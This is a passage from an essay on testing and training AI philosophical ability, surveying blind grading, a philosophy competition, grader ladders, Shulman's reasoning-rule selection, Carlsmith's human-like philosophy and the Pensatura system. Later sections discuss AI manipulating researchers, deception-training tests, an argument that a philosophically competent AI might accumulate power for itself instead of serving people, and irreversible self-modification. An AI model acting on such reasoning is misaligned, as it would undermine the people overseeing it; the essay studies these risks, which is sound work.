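This test can be scored without relying on a philosopher's opinion of the argument, which is a great advantage. But the questions that get answered are the ones experiments or proofs can settle, so they are the least typical of philosophy. A model could do very well on them and still be very bad at ethics. There are also too few of them. Measuring a model's accuracy to within 15 percentage points takes about 43 yes-or-no questions, and it may take decades for that many to be settled.

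### Blind grading by experts

For most of philosophy, researchers will have to use expert graders. The graders must not know who wrote each text, particularly if they agree with Schwitzgebel that authorship is evidence of quality. The human texts need as much care as the AI ones. *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on a forecasting site, proposes a simple test in which three judges with some training in philosophy each rank one AI idea among three from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Traders gave the AI ideas a 15% chance of being judged as good as the others.

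That comparison is demanding because an encyclopedia contains the ideas that survived, but it is also lenient because the organiser planned to select the AI ideas most likely to succeed. Three judgements are too few in any case. Even if the ideas were equally good, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of the three judges ranked the AI idea last.

Human texts for comparison are becoming harder to find. Weinberg (2026), in *Mini-Heap*, links to an essay by Amos Wollen about authors in philosophy journals who used AI without disclosing it. If some of the "human" papers are partly AI-written, human and AI writing will look more alike than they are. Weinberg also reports that AI writing was absent from American science and engineering dissertations before 2023, so older papers would be safe, but a model may have read them in training. The best solution is to pay philosophers to write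 new pieces under supervision.

### Agreement between models

An answer may seem more likely to be right if several models reach it separately. Suppose five models each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, all five will be right 16.8% of the time and all five wrong 0.24% of the time, so when they all agree, they will be right 98.6% of the time.

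If the five models instead repeat a common source on half of all questions, and that source is also right 70% of the time, they will all be right 43.4% of the time and all be wrong 15.1% of the time. When they all agree, they will therefore be right only 74% of the time, which is barely more often than a single model.

Real models are probably closer to the second case. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are all closely related because developers trained them on the web, either directly or through other models' outputs. This shared training data could explain Freeborn's finding that rival companies' models often agree on questions that divide philosophers.

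Researchers can use questions with known answers to estimate how often models make the same mistakes. If two models give the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict, their agreement on open questions is weak evidence that they are right. Researchers could also ask a model like talkie, which was trained on mostly different text. Its agreement with modern models would be stronger evidence, though it would share the prejudices of 1930 with the older books in their training data.

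### The AI Philosophy Competition

The largest public test under way is the first AI Philosophy Competition, which the philosophers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised to find out how good AI is at philosophy. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants had to explain their methods in a separate report. The organisers will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

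The twelve judges named in the announcement include David Chalmers, known for work on consciousness, and Hilary Greaves, who works on ethics and decision theory. The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can award another $5,000 for creative methods. Forethought is paying for the competition.

An excellent winning essay would show that current models can contribute to good philosophy with help, but it would show much less about what they usually produce. If only 1% of AI essays were good enough for a leading journal, 200 entries would still have an 87% chance of including at least one. Entrants may also have discarded dozens of drafts before submitting. Their reports on methods could be the most informative part of the competition if they record how many drafts there were and what the humans changed.

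The choice of judges matters too. The Leiter Reports post *AI Philosophy Competition* calls the panel good but skewed towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. If the best essays are all in formal epistemology, they will mainly confirm that AI does well in areas where part of the work can be checked.

A poor set of essays would be weak evidence of a lag. First prize is worth little more than the daily cost of a median OpenAI researcher's coding agents, so nobody had a financial reason to spend heavily on an entry. The rules also kept out some entrants. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg 2026) describes an email from "Clips", apparently an AI agent, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words but couldn't enter unless a human supplied a name and email address. Weinberg wondered whether the email was a prank. Clips argued that the results would show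 what AI does when a human vouches for it. That is correct, but a human who only uploads a file doesn't affect the philosophy.

The competition can't measure the gap, because it has no human essays for comparison and no equivalent in science. The Marc Sanders Foundation will come closer to providing the human comparison. *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the foundation will offer two $20,000 prizes for essays in the philosophy of mind, one that forbids AI assistance and one that allows it. David Sosa is administering both, and they have the same deadline at the end of February. But entrants choose which prize to enter, and the prize that allows AI also accepts essays written without it. If its winning essay is better, the reason may be that better philosophers entered. Grading all the essays together, with reports of AI use sealed until afterwards,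 would at least put them on one scale.

### Other explanations for a low score

A model can do badly on a philosophy test because researchers gave it poor prompts or settings. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) responds to several sceptical studies by showing that, with better prompts and settings, models identify and weigh morally relevant facts at least as well as human experts. Even some smaller models did well. Changing GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from off to high raised its accuracy on Jiang and Zhai's ordering questions from 77.1% to 99.9%.

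An apparent gap sometimes has a trivial cause. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reports that when a Qwen model was asked to rate philosophical critiques, most of its answers hit the length limit before it had finished reasoning, so it was retested with four times the limit. Such limits may hurt performance in philosophy more than in mathematics, where a wrong or missing answer is easier to notice. Researchers could let people who doubt that there is a gap choose the prompts and settings, using practice questions kept separate from the test. If the gap remains, weak prompting is an unlikely explanation.

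A grader could easily mistake poor writing for poor reasoning. Strohmaier describes an AI-written paper that exaggerated negligible details and put important information in an appendix. To test whether prose explains the AI essays' lower scores, an editor could restate every human and AI essay as numbered premises and a conclusion, and other graders could mark these versions. If the AI essays then score as well as the human ones, their prose was the problem. The editor must avoid repairing the arguments, and the method suits a proof-like argument better than an essay whose value lies in how it describes something.

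Graders may also mark down anything they suspect a machine wrote. Researchers could measure this by randomly labelling half of the human essays and half of the AI essays "AI-written", and telling the graders afterwards that the labels were random. Any difference in average grade between labelled and unlabelled essays would then come from the label. Graders' standards can also change over the years, as they may have in the three-year study that Weinberg reported. Regrading the same few essays every year would show whether they had.

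Training a model on the test questions can hide a gap, and developers can train on any published dataset, including Cooper and colleagues' rated arguments. Researchers should therefore keep some questions private and write new ones after a model's training ends. If the model does much worse on the new questions than on the old ones, while human experts find them equally difficult, its score on the old ones came partly from memory. Testing knowledge and reasoning separately also helps. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with one task on understanding legal theories and another on applying them in legal reasoning.

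### The smallest useful set of tests

Two of these tests, run in both philosophy and science, would be enough to show whether philosophy lags. Finding planted flaws would measure a model's skill at criticism. To measure constructive work, experts would compare a model's and a professional's answers to a new research question without knowing which was which. If they prefer the model's answer in 80% of comparisons in science and 50% in philosophy, the gap is 30 percentage points. With 200 comparisons in each field, the margin of error on the gap is about 10 points. At two hours per comparison, the grading would take 400 hours in each field, which a large developer could easily afford.

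Researchers would need to run both tests on at least two generations of models, because a single round can't show whether a gap is closing. They would also need scientific questions hard enough that the models sometimes lose. Otherwise the science score would stay at 100% and any improvement in philosophy would look like catching up.

Both sides should agree on the thresholds before anyone sees the results. If the gap on private questions is below 10 points on both tests and in both generations, people who expect a lag should count that against their view. They could still argue that a lag will appear later, but not that training on checkable answers has already produced one.

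A gap above 20 points on both tests would count against the view that general ability carries over to philosophy, if people who hold that view chose the prompts and the gap doesn't narrow in the second generation even though the models improve at science. If the models match experts at finding flaws but do much worse than them on constructive work, each side is right about part of philosophy.

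## Proposals for training AI to do philosophy better

If tests like these found a gap, developers could try to close it by training models specifically for philosophy. The first step may take few resources. When researchers trained a small model on 262 of Cooper and colleagues' rated critiques, its error on new ones fell by more than half. But that model was learning to match human raters, and a developer who wants AI to surpass human philosophers needs a way to keep improving it once human ratings no longer help.

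### A ladder of graders

In the guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that human philosophers first write tests of philosophical skill and grade a model's arguments. Developers would train the model to get higher grades until it argued somewhat better than its graders. That model would then grade the next one, and so on up an "escalating ladder".

Graders would score the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion, unless it was so absurd that the reasoning must have been faulty. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models answer philosophical questions worse than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates, so professional philosophers should be able to grade the first round easily.

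The plan then needs graders who can recognise philosophy better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog finds this plausible because it is easier to see that Derek Parfit did excellent philosophy than to do it at that level. A reader of the Forethought essay replied that this was not at all obvious. Most readers also know Parfit's reputation before reading him, and other philosophers took years of argument to establish it. A model grading a new argument would have no established reputation to rely on. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought's podcast, doubted that models grading their successors would work as well as the plan requires.

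A calculation with invented numbers shows how errors could build up. If the human philosophers' ranking of arguments has a correlation of 0.7 with the arguments' true quality, and each new grader keeps 80% of the previous grader's correlation, the correlation falls to about 0.23 after five rounds (0.7 × 0.8⁵).

Training would still help at that point, but less. If a developer picks the argument a grader rates highest out of eight, its true quality exceeds the mean by an average of about 1.42 standard deviations times the correlation between the grader's ratings and true quality. This gain is one standard deviation with the human graders and a third of one after five rounds. Each round brings only 80% of the previous round's gain, so the total gain can never exceed five times that of the first round.

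An optimist could dispute the 80% figure, because better philosophers may also be better judges. Each model might then grade more accurately than the one before, and the gains would grow. But the calculation is too optimistic in one respect, since it treats a grader's mistakes as random. Training favours answers that score well, including those the grader overrates. Dai doubts that human evaluations are safe when a superhuman system is optimising against them.

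Researchers could use mathematics to test how well models grade their successors. They would train a series of models on problems with known answers, but hide the answers and have each model grade the next. Afterwards they would use the answers to check how well each grader had separated right solutions from wrong ones. Poor grading would be a very bad sign for philosophy, but good grading would be weaker evidence, because mistakes are easier to spot in mathematics. Researchers could also run a small version of the test in philosophy, starting with undergraduates grading a weak model, then ask professionals whether the later models had surpassed the undergraduates.

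The ladder could also fail with perfectly accurate graders, because the ideal Kantian may be as skilled a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian. Grading for skill would then never decide between them. Bentham's Bulldog expects that enough competence would reveal which moral theories are true, as enough competence in biology reveals that evolution is true. But biologists also had physical evidence, such as fossils, to test their theories against. Researchers could start one ladder with Kantian graders and another with utilitarian graders, then see whether the models at the top agree. Agreement would be some evidence that skill leads to the same moral theory from either starting point, though it could also result from the models' similar training text.

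### Learning how to reason from questions with answers

The ladder relies on philosophical judgement from the first round. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, would rather find out which ways of reasoning work on questions people can check, then apply them to ones they can't. He explains the idea in *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

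Shulman starts from constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed. Developers write rules in ordinary language, such as a rule against lying, and a model judges which of two answers follows them better. The same method could train a system to follow rules of good reasoning, such as asking whether an argument would still seem convincing if it favoured the other political side, or stating a hypothesis before looking at the data. Developers would train systems on different sets of rules, test the systems on questions with known answers, and keep the set of rules that produced the best results.

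Bentham's Bulldog describes a more ambitious version, the "Carl plan", in which the systems are superintelligent and differ in their whole approach to forming beliefs. For instance, some would give intuitions more weight, or prefer simple theories even when a complicated one fits the data better. People would then ask the best-performing system, or a mixture of the best few, philosophical questions.

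People can already test some rules of reasoning this way. Shulman's example is the registered report, where a journal decides before anyone knows the results whether to publish a study. He says that only about half of ordinary findings in prestigious journals may hold up when other researchers repeat the work, while registered reports seem to hold up about as often as their statistics imply.

He wants the set of rules to be small and simple, so that nobody can build the answers into it. A small set is also less likely to do well by luck. Suppose researchers try 100 sets of rules on 30 yes-or-no questions, and each set has a 60% chance of giving the right answer to each question. If the sets' errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one set gets 24 or more right, so the best set will probably appear to be at least 80% accurate. Researchers would need to test it on new questions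 to find out that it was no better than the others.

Shulman would also train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules. If it kept failing, and an honest system kept succeeding, the rules would be good protection against bad arguments. This test works where someone knows the truth and can tell whether the deception succeeded. For ethical questions, researchers would have to assume that the rules also protect against bad arguments there.

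Dai objects to that assumption. In a 2023 online exchange, Shulman told Dai that AI could make the self-correcting parts of science require far fewer resources and extend them to every subject, including philosophy. He expected strong agreement to follow if this worked. Dai had not seen the ideas in enough detail to judge them, and replied that many new ideas in philosophy and AI safety don't work out. Dai's suspicion of methods meant to work equally well for science and philosophy comes from this reply.

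Someone asked Dai whether people who are good at science are so different from people who are good at philosophy, since Dai seemed to be good at both. Dai replied that many people are much better at technical work and much worse at philosophy. Cryptographers, for example, have to be both clever and careful, yet most are not particularly good philosophers. Dai suspected that philosophy also requires good intuitions, but could not say what those consist of.

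This is weak evidence, because most cryptographers have never tried hard to do philosophy. But it points to the correlation that Shulman's plan depends on, between how well a way of reasoning does on checkable questions and how well it does in philosophy. The best of 100 candidates will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the checkable questions. If the correlation is 0.8, that candidate should be about 2 standard deviations above average in philosophy. If the correlation is 0.2, it should be about half a standard deviation above average, and if the correlation is zero, it should be no better at philosophy than a candidate picked at random.

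Shulman came closest to replying a year later, when Rob Wiblin asked him in the 80,000 Hours interview where the feedback for philosophy would come from. Shulman thought that applying well-tested rules to philosophical questions would be "better than the way that we do it naively, and probably quite dramatically so". Researchers could also test the rules on hard questions from the past, for example by checking whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1900 could foresee quantum mechanics.

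The first part of this reply is compatible with much of what Dai believes. Rules against bias could improve philosophy a lot and still leave it far behind science. The second part is less helpful. Quantum mechanics is physics, so success would show only that the rules work on very hard scientific questions. There are also few such questions to use. Shulman points out that large historical facts are connected, so a system trained on the answer about quantum mechanics has a head start on a question about nuclear weapons.

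When Wiblin asked for a philosophical dispute that AI might settle, Shulman chose old examples to avoid offending anyone. People defended the divine right of kings by claiming that God had given monarchs a mandate. They kept women out of professions partly on the grounds that women didn't want to enter them, which would have made the ban pointless. In both cases, moral views rested on claims that were false or made no sense, and better reasoning about facts and logic would have weakened those views. The plan looks strongest for disputes like these, and much less useful when two people agree on all the facts about animals but disagree about how much a pig's suffering matters.

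A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay argued that if philosophy differs from checkable subjects, people should try to adjust for the differences instead of just trusting whichever system wins. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the tests should include philosophical questions where people are already confident of the answer. The reader thought this was an improvement but still wanted people to ask whether the winning system's basic rules seemed plausible in themselves. The plan was attractive because it needed so little human philosophical judgement, and both suggestions would make it need more.

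### Carlsmith's human-like philosophy

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, is less concerned with finding the true moral theory. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), he argues that AI systems will need philosophy because they will have to apply human concepts in situations no human has faced. People learn what "honest" means from ordinary cases. When they face an unusual case, they weigh their intuitions about it against general principles and revise one or both until they agree.

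Carlsmith uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He avoids the word "correct" because there may be no correct way to extend some concepts. Two people with the same moral outlook might develop it differently when they consider medical experiments on pigs, and perhaps no fact would show that either was mistaken. If so, teaching AI to do philosophy might be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching them physics.

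A system must be able to reason in this way, and it must also do so when it acts. Carlsmith expects the ability to come by default eventually, though perhaps later than people need it, and thinks getting systems to use it will be harder. His main worry would therefore remain even if there were no gap in competence, because a system could do well on every test in the previous section and still reason differently when making decisions.

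His best example is manipulation. A very capable system may be able to predict how every phrase it could use would affect a listener. Some of those phrases would be manipulative and others would be fair persuasion, but people have never had to draw the line for a speaker with so much power over the listener. The system can't always ask the person, because they may not understand the situation or there may be no time. It may also be able to predict that one wording of the question will get a yes and another a no, in which case choosing the wording raises the same problem of manipulation.

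Carlsmith nevertheless thinks an imperfect match with human reasoning could be enough. Two people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and both be honest whenever it counts. A system's concepts only need to work in the cases that actually come up, not in every case a philosopher could invent. People constantly get philosophical questions wrong and usually recover. It also doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. Developers could first build systems that are safe in these obvious ways, then use them to work on the harder questions. Manipulation is an exception that worries him, because these systems could already be manipulating the researchers who rely on them.

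He would collect first-rate training examples of people extending a principle to a new case in the middle of doing something, which journal articles seldom show. He would also train related skills, such as the careful analysis found in law and the humility found in good forecasting. Researchers would then let models reflect at length on their own values, in a contained setting, and see what they concluded. This is a research programme, and he has not shown that any of it works.

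In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai objects that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree. A system that learned from one tradition would impose that tradition on everyone else, while one that reproduced the whole range of human philosophy would also reproduce its mistakes. Another reader worries that AI trained on human examples would get stuck in the same deadlocks as human philosophers.

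Carlsmith can answer that his definition depends on what people would accept "on reflection", after thinking it through. He gives the example of someone who first believes that eating meat is fine and later decides that it is wrong. A model could learn how people revise their views without being tied to the views they hold now. He compares the question of whose philosophy a model should learn to the question of whose wishes an AI system should serve, and leaves both open.

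This answer addresses the worry about deadlock better than the worry about error. What people would endorse on reflection may be the best standard available if there are no moral truths independent of human attitudes. But if there are such truths, people could reflect indefinitely and still miss them, and a system trained to reason as they do would miss them too. Peter Singer argued in 1974 that many moral intuitions may be left over from discarded religions and outdated customs, in which case bringing principles into line with them proves little. A third commenter cited Singer's paper and warned against building this balancing of intuitions and principles into the definition of human-like philosophy, though Carlsmith had described it only as what philosophers typically do.

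### Pensatura and the record of arguments

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros work on systems built around a model. Their *Metaphilosophy* paper, *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, described tools to help human philosophers, such as ones that recommend papers or translate arguments into formal logic. The most ambitious tool would let a philosopher enter thousands of claims about a topic and get back the sets of claims that are consistent. The paper explicitly set aside systems that would do philosophy themselves. Clay now thinks they underestimated how soon such systems would come, and Pensatura is their attempt to build one.

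Pensatura records each argument's premises and, separately, a claim about how they support the conclusion. An argument from the earlier paper shows why the separation is useful. Its first premise is that there could be a physical duplicate of a person that isn't conscious. The second is that if so, eliminative materialism (roughly, the view that minds as people ordinarily think of them don't exist) is false. The support claim would be that the falsity of eliminative materialism follows logically from the two premises, which Lean can confirm. Someone who thinks such a duplicate is imaginable but impossible would attach an objection to the first premise, and Lean can't assess that objection.

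A record like this makes mistakes easier to trace. If someone refutes a premise, others can find every conclusion that relied on it. Clay adds that the system keeps rival readings of a source and distinguishes what an author argued from later improvements, which should help with the invented attributions that chatbots produce. But a bad conclusion could get into the record, and later inquiries could build on it. The ladder has a similar problem, though people can read and correct a written record much more easily than a model's internal numbers.

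The prototype also has what Clay calls machinery for probabilistic assessment. Suppose a valid argument has six independent premises, each 95% likely. The chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the conclusion is at least that likely. If each premise is only 85% likely, the figure falls to 38%. A model that slightly overestimates the probability of each premise can therefore greatly overestimate the probability of the conclusion, and neither Lean nor the record will reveal the error.

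Clay says the prototype already has these features and uses about 2 billion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. Clay expects that to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. Clay wants it to eventually provide "philosophy on demand", quick enough to inform a decision and good enough to challenge the best philosophers working on the question. For example, an AI company might ask it how much authority to give a research system that helped to design the tests it has just passed.

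Clay finds the prototype more impressive than anything imaginable in 2019, but a builder's impression is no substitute for blind grading. Clay is also asking philosophers to help define success. Weinberg, who published the announcement, is ambivalent. He doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers and worries about what such technology might replace.

A fair test would give the same model the same questions and the same number of tokens, once inside Pensatura and once with a simple instruction to think hard and check its work. If philosophers who didn't know which answers were which preferred Pensatura's, its structure would be responsible for the improvement. Otherwise the improvement would come from the model or the extra computing power, which are also available to scientists. In that case, Pensatura could produce better philosophy every year without narrowing the gap between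 AI's philosophical and scientific abilities.

### Asking AI for a better plan

Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic partly because advanced AI systems could do an enormous amount of work on this problem and may come up with schemes nobody has thought of. Carlsmith also wants AI help with every part of his programme. He hopes AI systems will first speed up research that experiments can check, and that this will give people better ways to judge research that experiments can't.

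Part of that work doesn't need philosophical skill. An AI system could run a thousand small ladders in mathematics and report which kinds of grader lose the least accuracy. But as Bentham's Bulldog concedes, designing a good scheme might already require the ability to answer questions that nobody can check. Choosing between schemes might require it too, and a system that is better at arguing may also be better at persuading people to adopt a bad one.

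Bentham's Bulldog proposes using several methods and trusting them where they agree. Their agreement would be the strongest evidence if the methods could fail for different reasons. Shulman's plan could select a way of reasoning that works only in science, while a ladder could pass on the prejudices of its initial graders. If both methods gave the same answer, that would be some evidence that neither fault had produced it, though weaker evidence if both methods had started from the same model.

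## Whether AI strong in science but weak in philosophy is safer or more dangerous

Michael Dickens would like AI to help write philosophical proofs, but he has doubts about training it to be better at philosophy. Such training makes sense only if a system that is strong in science but weak in philosophy is more dangerous than one that is good at both. Dai thinks the first kind of system could cause people to lose most of the future's potential value. But one can also reasonably argue that a system that is weak in philosophy is easier to control.

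### Decisions that can't wait

Asked for a concrete example of the danger, Dai described a superintelligent AI that is otherwise aligned with its user, at a time when events are moving very fast by human standards. The AI has to decide which alliances to join, how to bargain, whether to modify itself, how to treat other AI systems that may matter morally, and how to respond to threats. It can't just ask the user, who may not be good at philosophy either, and it can't accurately predict what the user would conclude after thinking about these questions for a very long time.

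An AI that is excellent at engineering could still go wrong in bargaining. Suppose two AI systems have to divide something worth 100, and each can irrevocably commit to accepting no less than 70. If only one commits, it gets 70 and the other does best to take the remaining 30. If both commit, they can't agree and both get nothing. Each system therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully. Dai calls this a "commitment race". Extra computing power doesn't solve the problem, because both systems can use it to commit sooner. A system could adopt a policy of ignoring commitments that others make only to exploit it, but decision theorists haven't settled when that is rational.

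Self-modification could make such a mistake permanent. If a system rewrote itself to follow a mistaken theory of rational choice, the new version would use that theory to judge whether the change had been a good idea.

These risks could add up over many decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes ten irreversible decisions, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious philosophical error. The chance that it makes no such error is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Halving the error rate to 5% would raise that chance to about 60%. Making five of the ten decisions reversible would help about as much, since the chance of no irreversible error would then be about 59%.

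Real errors would probably not be independent. If all ten decisions rested on the same theory, there might be a 90% chance that all were right and a 10% chance that all were wrong.

People would also make mistakes if they took these decisions themselves. With a 15% error rate, they would have only a 20% chance of making no mistakes, so the AI would be an improvement. In the essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog argues that an AI system resembling an extremely sharp philosopher would make decisions sensibly and carefully, and better than we can otherwise expect, but would probably still lose most of the future's potential value because it wouldn't answer all the hardest questions correctly. A system whose philosophy lagged behind its science might not even reach that standard.

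### Powerful technology in human hands

The gap can be dangerous even when people make the decisions. Dai also worries that people will lack the wisdom to handle the technology AI gives them. For example, it may become possible to make a society's values permanent, and many people might choose to do so to show loyalty to their religion or ideology. An AI system that was good at engineering but poor at philosophy could build what they asked for and might not be able to explain why they should hesitate.

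Someone who questioned Dai thought people would easily notice if AI was bad at philosophy and would not voluntarily give it power, just as they wouldn't employ it as a mathematician if it was bad at mathematics. The questioner also asked why bad philosophy was a more pressing problem than, say, economic policies that look good but aren't. Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies.

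In a reply to Will Aldred, Dai gave a reason to doubt that people would notice. Almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy at the time, but many more people might if it seemed to improve, even if it had improved less than it appeared to. This has since become more plausible. By 2025, the raters in Meng and colleagues' study scored a model's short answers above those of philosophy professors, though this doesn't show that the model reasoned better. A system that is obviously bad at philosophy may therefore be less dangerous than one that is only somewhat bad at it.

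Weakness in philosophy could also hold back AI safety research. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) calls the investment needed to keep a technology safe a "safety tax". This tax rises if AI automates capabilities research before safety research. Cotton-Barratt thinks this order is likely, partly because progress in capabilities is easier to measure, and partly because recognising which research directions are safer may require philosophical competence.

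Cotton-Barratt tentatively expects the danger to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as smart as people have few ways to cause a global catastrophe. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, researchers will probably have had much more practice at keeping it safe, and the systems will probably be philosophically competent "in some sense". If this is right, a lag of a few years in AI's philosophical competence would do the most harm between these two stages, even if that competence later caught up completely.

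### The case for a poor philosopher

Dai's own arguments suggest that a more philosophical system may be harder to keep obedient. Dai thinks a thoughtful person who is uncertain about morality should avoid moral catastrophes, gather generally useful resources, and decide how to use them once moral philosophy has been worked out. Dai calls this "option value maximization", and thinks a philosophically competent AI would seem to have the same reason to do it for itself instead of simply serving people. To its developer, this would look a lot like power-seeking. A system that never considered whether it ought to obey would not have this reason to stop obeying.

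But an AI that is weak in philosophy may also be easy to talk out of its instructions. If it can't construct an argument for disobeying, it may also fail to see the flaw in one that a user gives it. Models in the studies of moral judgement often changed their verdicts when researchers reworded a story, and one model often sided with whoever told the story. Such a system would stop obeying its developer once someone else framed the situation differently. Training for loyalty might prevent this by suppressing doubt, but it would also make the system reason somewhat worse.

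Dickens is more concerned about the people who talk to AI. He worries that training AI in philosophy would make it better at persuading people of false philosophical views and make it harder to notice when an AI system has the wrong aims. Both problems arise because it is hard to tell whether a philosophical position is correct. He has no strong view about how important this is.

Training that makes a system more accurate could still spread more false beliefs if it also makes the system more persuasive. Suppose a system argues for 1,000 philosophical claims, 20% of them false, and people accept 30% of the claims, true and false alike. They gain 60 false beliefs and 240 true ones. If training halves the share of false claims to 10% but raises the acceptance rate to 80%, they gain 80 false beliefs and 720 true ones. Most people would call that progress, unless one of the extra false beliefs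 led to something irreversible. If training had raised the acceptance rate to 80% without improving accuracy, people would have gained 160 false beliefs.

Keeping AI bad at philosophy wouldn't remove this risk, because a system can learn to persuade people from advertising, politics or any training that rewards it for pleasing users. Dai expects developers to optimise AI for persuasion anyway, leaving people unable to defend themselves against bad arguments that sound good. In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019), Dai suggests that AI could help protect them if researchers understood philosophical reasoning well enough for AI to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. So persuasive skill without philosophical competence is probably the worst combination, and Dickens's worry counts mainly against training that doesn't distinguish good arguments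 from persuasive ones, which may well include training that relies on human or model graders.

An AI that is weak in philosophy might also leave the big questions to people. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith says developers should focus on systems that follow instructions, don't go rogue, and improve how a civilisation deals with future problems, including philosophical ones. Such systems would not need to be fit to govern that civilisation themselves.

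In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer offers a parable that suggests what could go wrong with AI that is strong in science but weak in philosophy. He imagines people who serve ants, using abilities the ants lack to do immediate tasks that support them. When ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the people don't know what to do, or even whether they should respond. They go on doing their tasks well while the colonies collapse.

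Unlike ants, human users can describe a problem and ask for help with it. The parable fits best when the problem involves something that people have no concept of or didn't mention in their instructions. An AI system that was good at science might then be the only one able to notice the problem, but it would need some philosophical judgement to see that it mattered.

### How many answers people need first

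In the 2019 post, Dai argues that a good long-term future seems to require correct answers to many hard philosophical questions. Dai had thought of three ways to get them:

- People could solve the important problems themselves before building advanced AI.
- They could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into AI.
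- They could have AI learn philosophy from people, or use simulations of people to do it.

Others had suggested two more. The world could stop technological progress after building AI but before settling space, and spend thousands or millions of years thinking. Or AI systems could accept correction from their users, and enough users could care about philosophy to eventually get most of the answers right. Dai thought something would probably go wrong with each of the five.

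Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already challenged the idea that people need the answers so soon. He did so in a discussion of *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016), a post about systems that learn what people want by observing them. Armstrong argued that such a system would have to do moral philosophy exactly as a human would, and do it well, although nobody can define what that means. Dai agreed and predicted that moral philosophy would be one of the last activities to benefit much from AI.

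In a reply to Dai, Christiano rejected the earlier view that people had to resolve many philosophical questions before building AI because they would have to lock in the answers at that point. He accepted that ignorance would do some harm, for example in bargaining or in deciding how much extinction risk to accept for faster progress. But he tentatively expected the total harm from philosophical error to be "modest over the next subjective century". He also thought that Dai overestimated how much more AI would speed up technology than philosophy, though he was less confident of this than he was that AI control and metaphilosophy should be treated as separate problems.

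Dai and Christiano may disagree mostly about how often a philosophical error does permanent damage. In the toy calculation, if only one error in ten did so, the risk per decision would be 1%, and the chance of getting through all ten decisions without permanent damage would rise from 35% to 90%. Christiano also limited his claim to a "subjective" century, presumably a hundred years as experienced by the minds doing the thinking. If those minds worked a hundred times faster than people, the century would last one calendar year.

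Carlsmith gives another reason to expect the damage to be limited. When we can't easily tell whether a concept applies to a strange case, the answer often matters less. Someone who values life may be unsure whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program counts as alive, but whatever makes them unsure also makes the pattern less like the things they value. This seems right for that example but is less reassuring about AI consciousness, because a mind could be very unlike a human one and still suffer just as much.

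A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the answers needed for a pretty good future may be much easier to find than those needed for the best possible one. Dai agreed there was a significant chance of getting lucky this way, but thought people trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe shouldn't rely on it. The disagreement is as much about standards as about AI, because someone who would be satisfied with many happy lives has less to fear from bad philosophy than someone who counts every missed opportunity in the universe as a loss.

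### Weak and strong philosophical competence

Aldred gave the 30 to 40% odds of competence by default in a reply to *AI safety tax dynamics*. Cotton-Barratt then explained "in some sense" by distinguishing two kinds of competence. *Strong philosophical competence* covers all philosophical questions, including those that don't seem to have any empirical grounding, such as questions in metaethics. *Weak philosophical competence* covers only complex questions that ultimately have empirical answers. Nobody can test those answers yet, but clear ways of thinking may lead to better predictions.

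The prediction about systems close to strong superintelligence was only about weak competence. Cotton-Barratt thinks weak competence could still improve safety a great deal, because researchers need it to predict whether a stronger system would do something that well-informed people would regard as terrible. If people have kept AI trying to do what its users want until systems have weak competence, the risk of failing at this later would be a fairly small part of the total. But Cotton-Barratt doesn't claim that weak competence would be enough to design a system that could safely be given supreme power.

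Aldred objected that high-energy physics also fits the definition of weak competence, and that a system could be superhuman at physics and still do something terrible. Cotton-Barratt agreed that training a system in one or two such fields might not make it generally competent, but would expect general competence from a system that did well in about five such fields without training in any of them.

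Aldred then asked whether weak competence was supposed to be part of intent alignment. Christiano defines an intent-aligned AI as one that tries to do what a person wants now, so it doesn't need to recognise what that person would want if they knew more. Cotton-Barratt explained that weak competence is a separate ability that would help researchers achieve intent alignment. Aldred had come to think that weak competence was also very neglected, and that "things could go badly, fast" if researchers achieved intent alignment without it.

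The distinction helps show which dangers a system could pose despite being excellent at science. A system with weak but not strong competence might reliably predict that people would later regret a plan, without knowing whether they would be right to. But the line between the two is not sharp, because predicting what a well-informed person would think requires first deciding what counts as informing someone fairly. If the order in which people hear the facts changes their verdict, no experiment can show which order is right.

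### Who decides, and how fast

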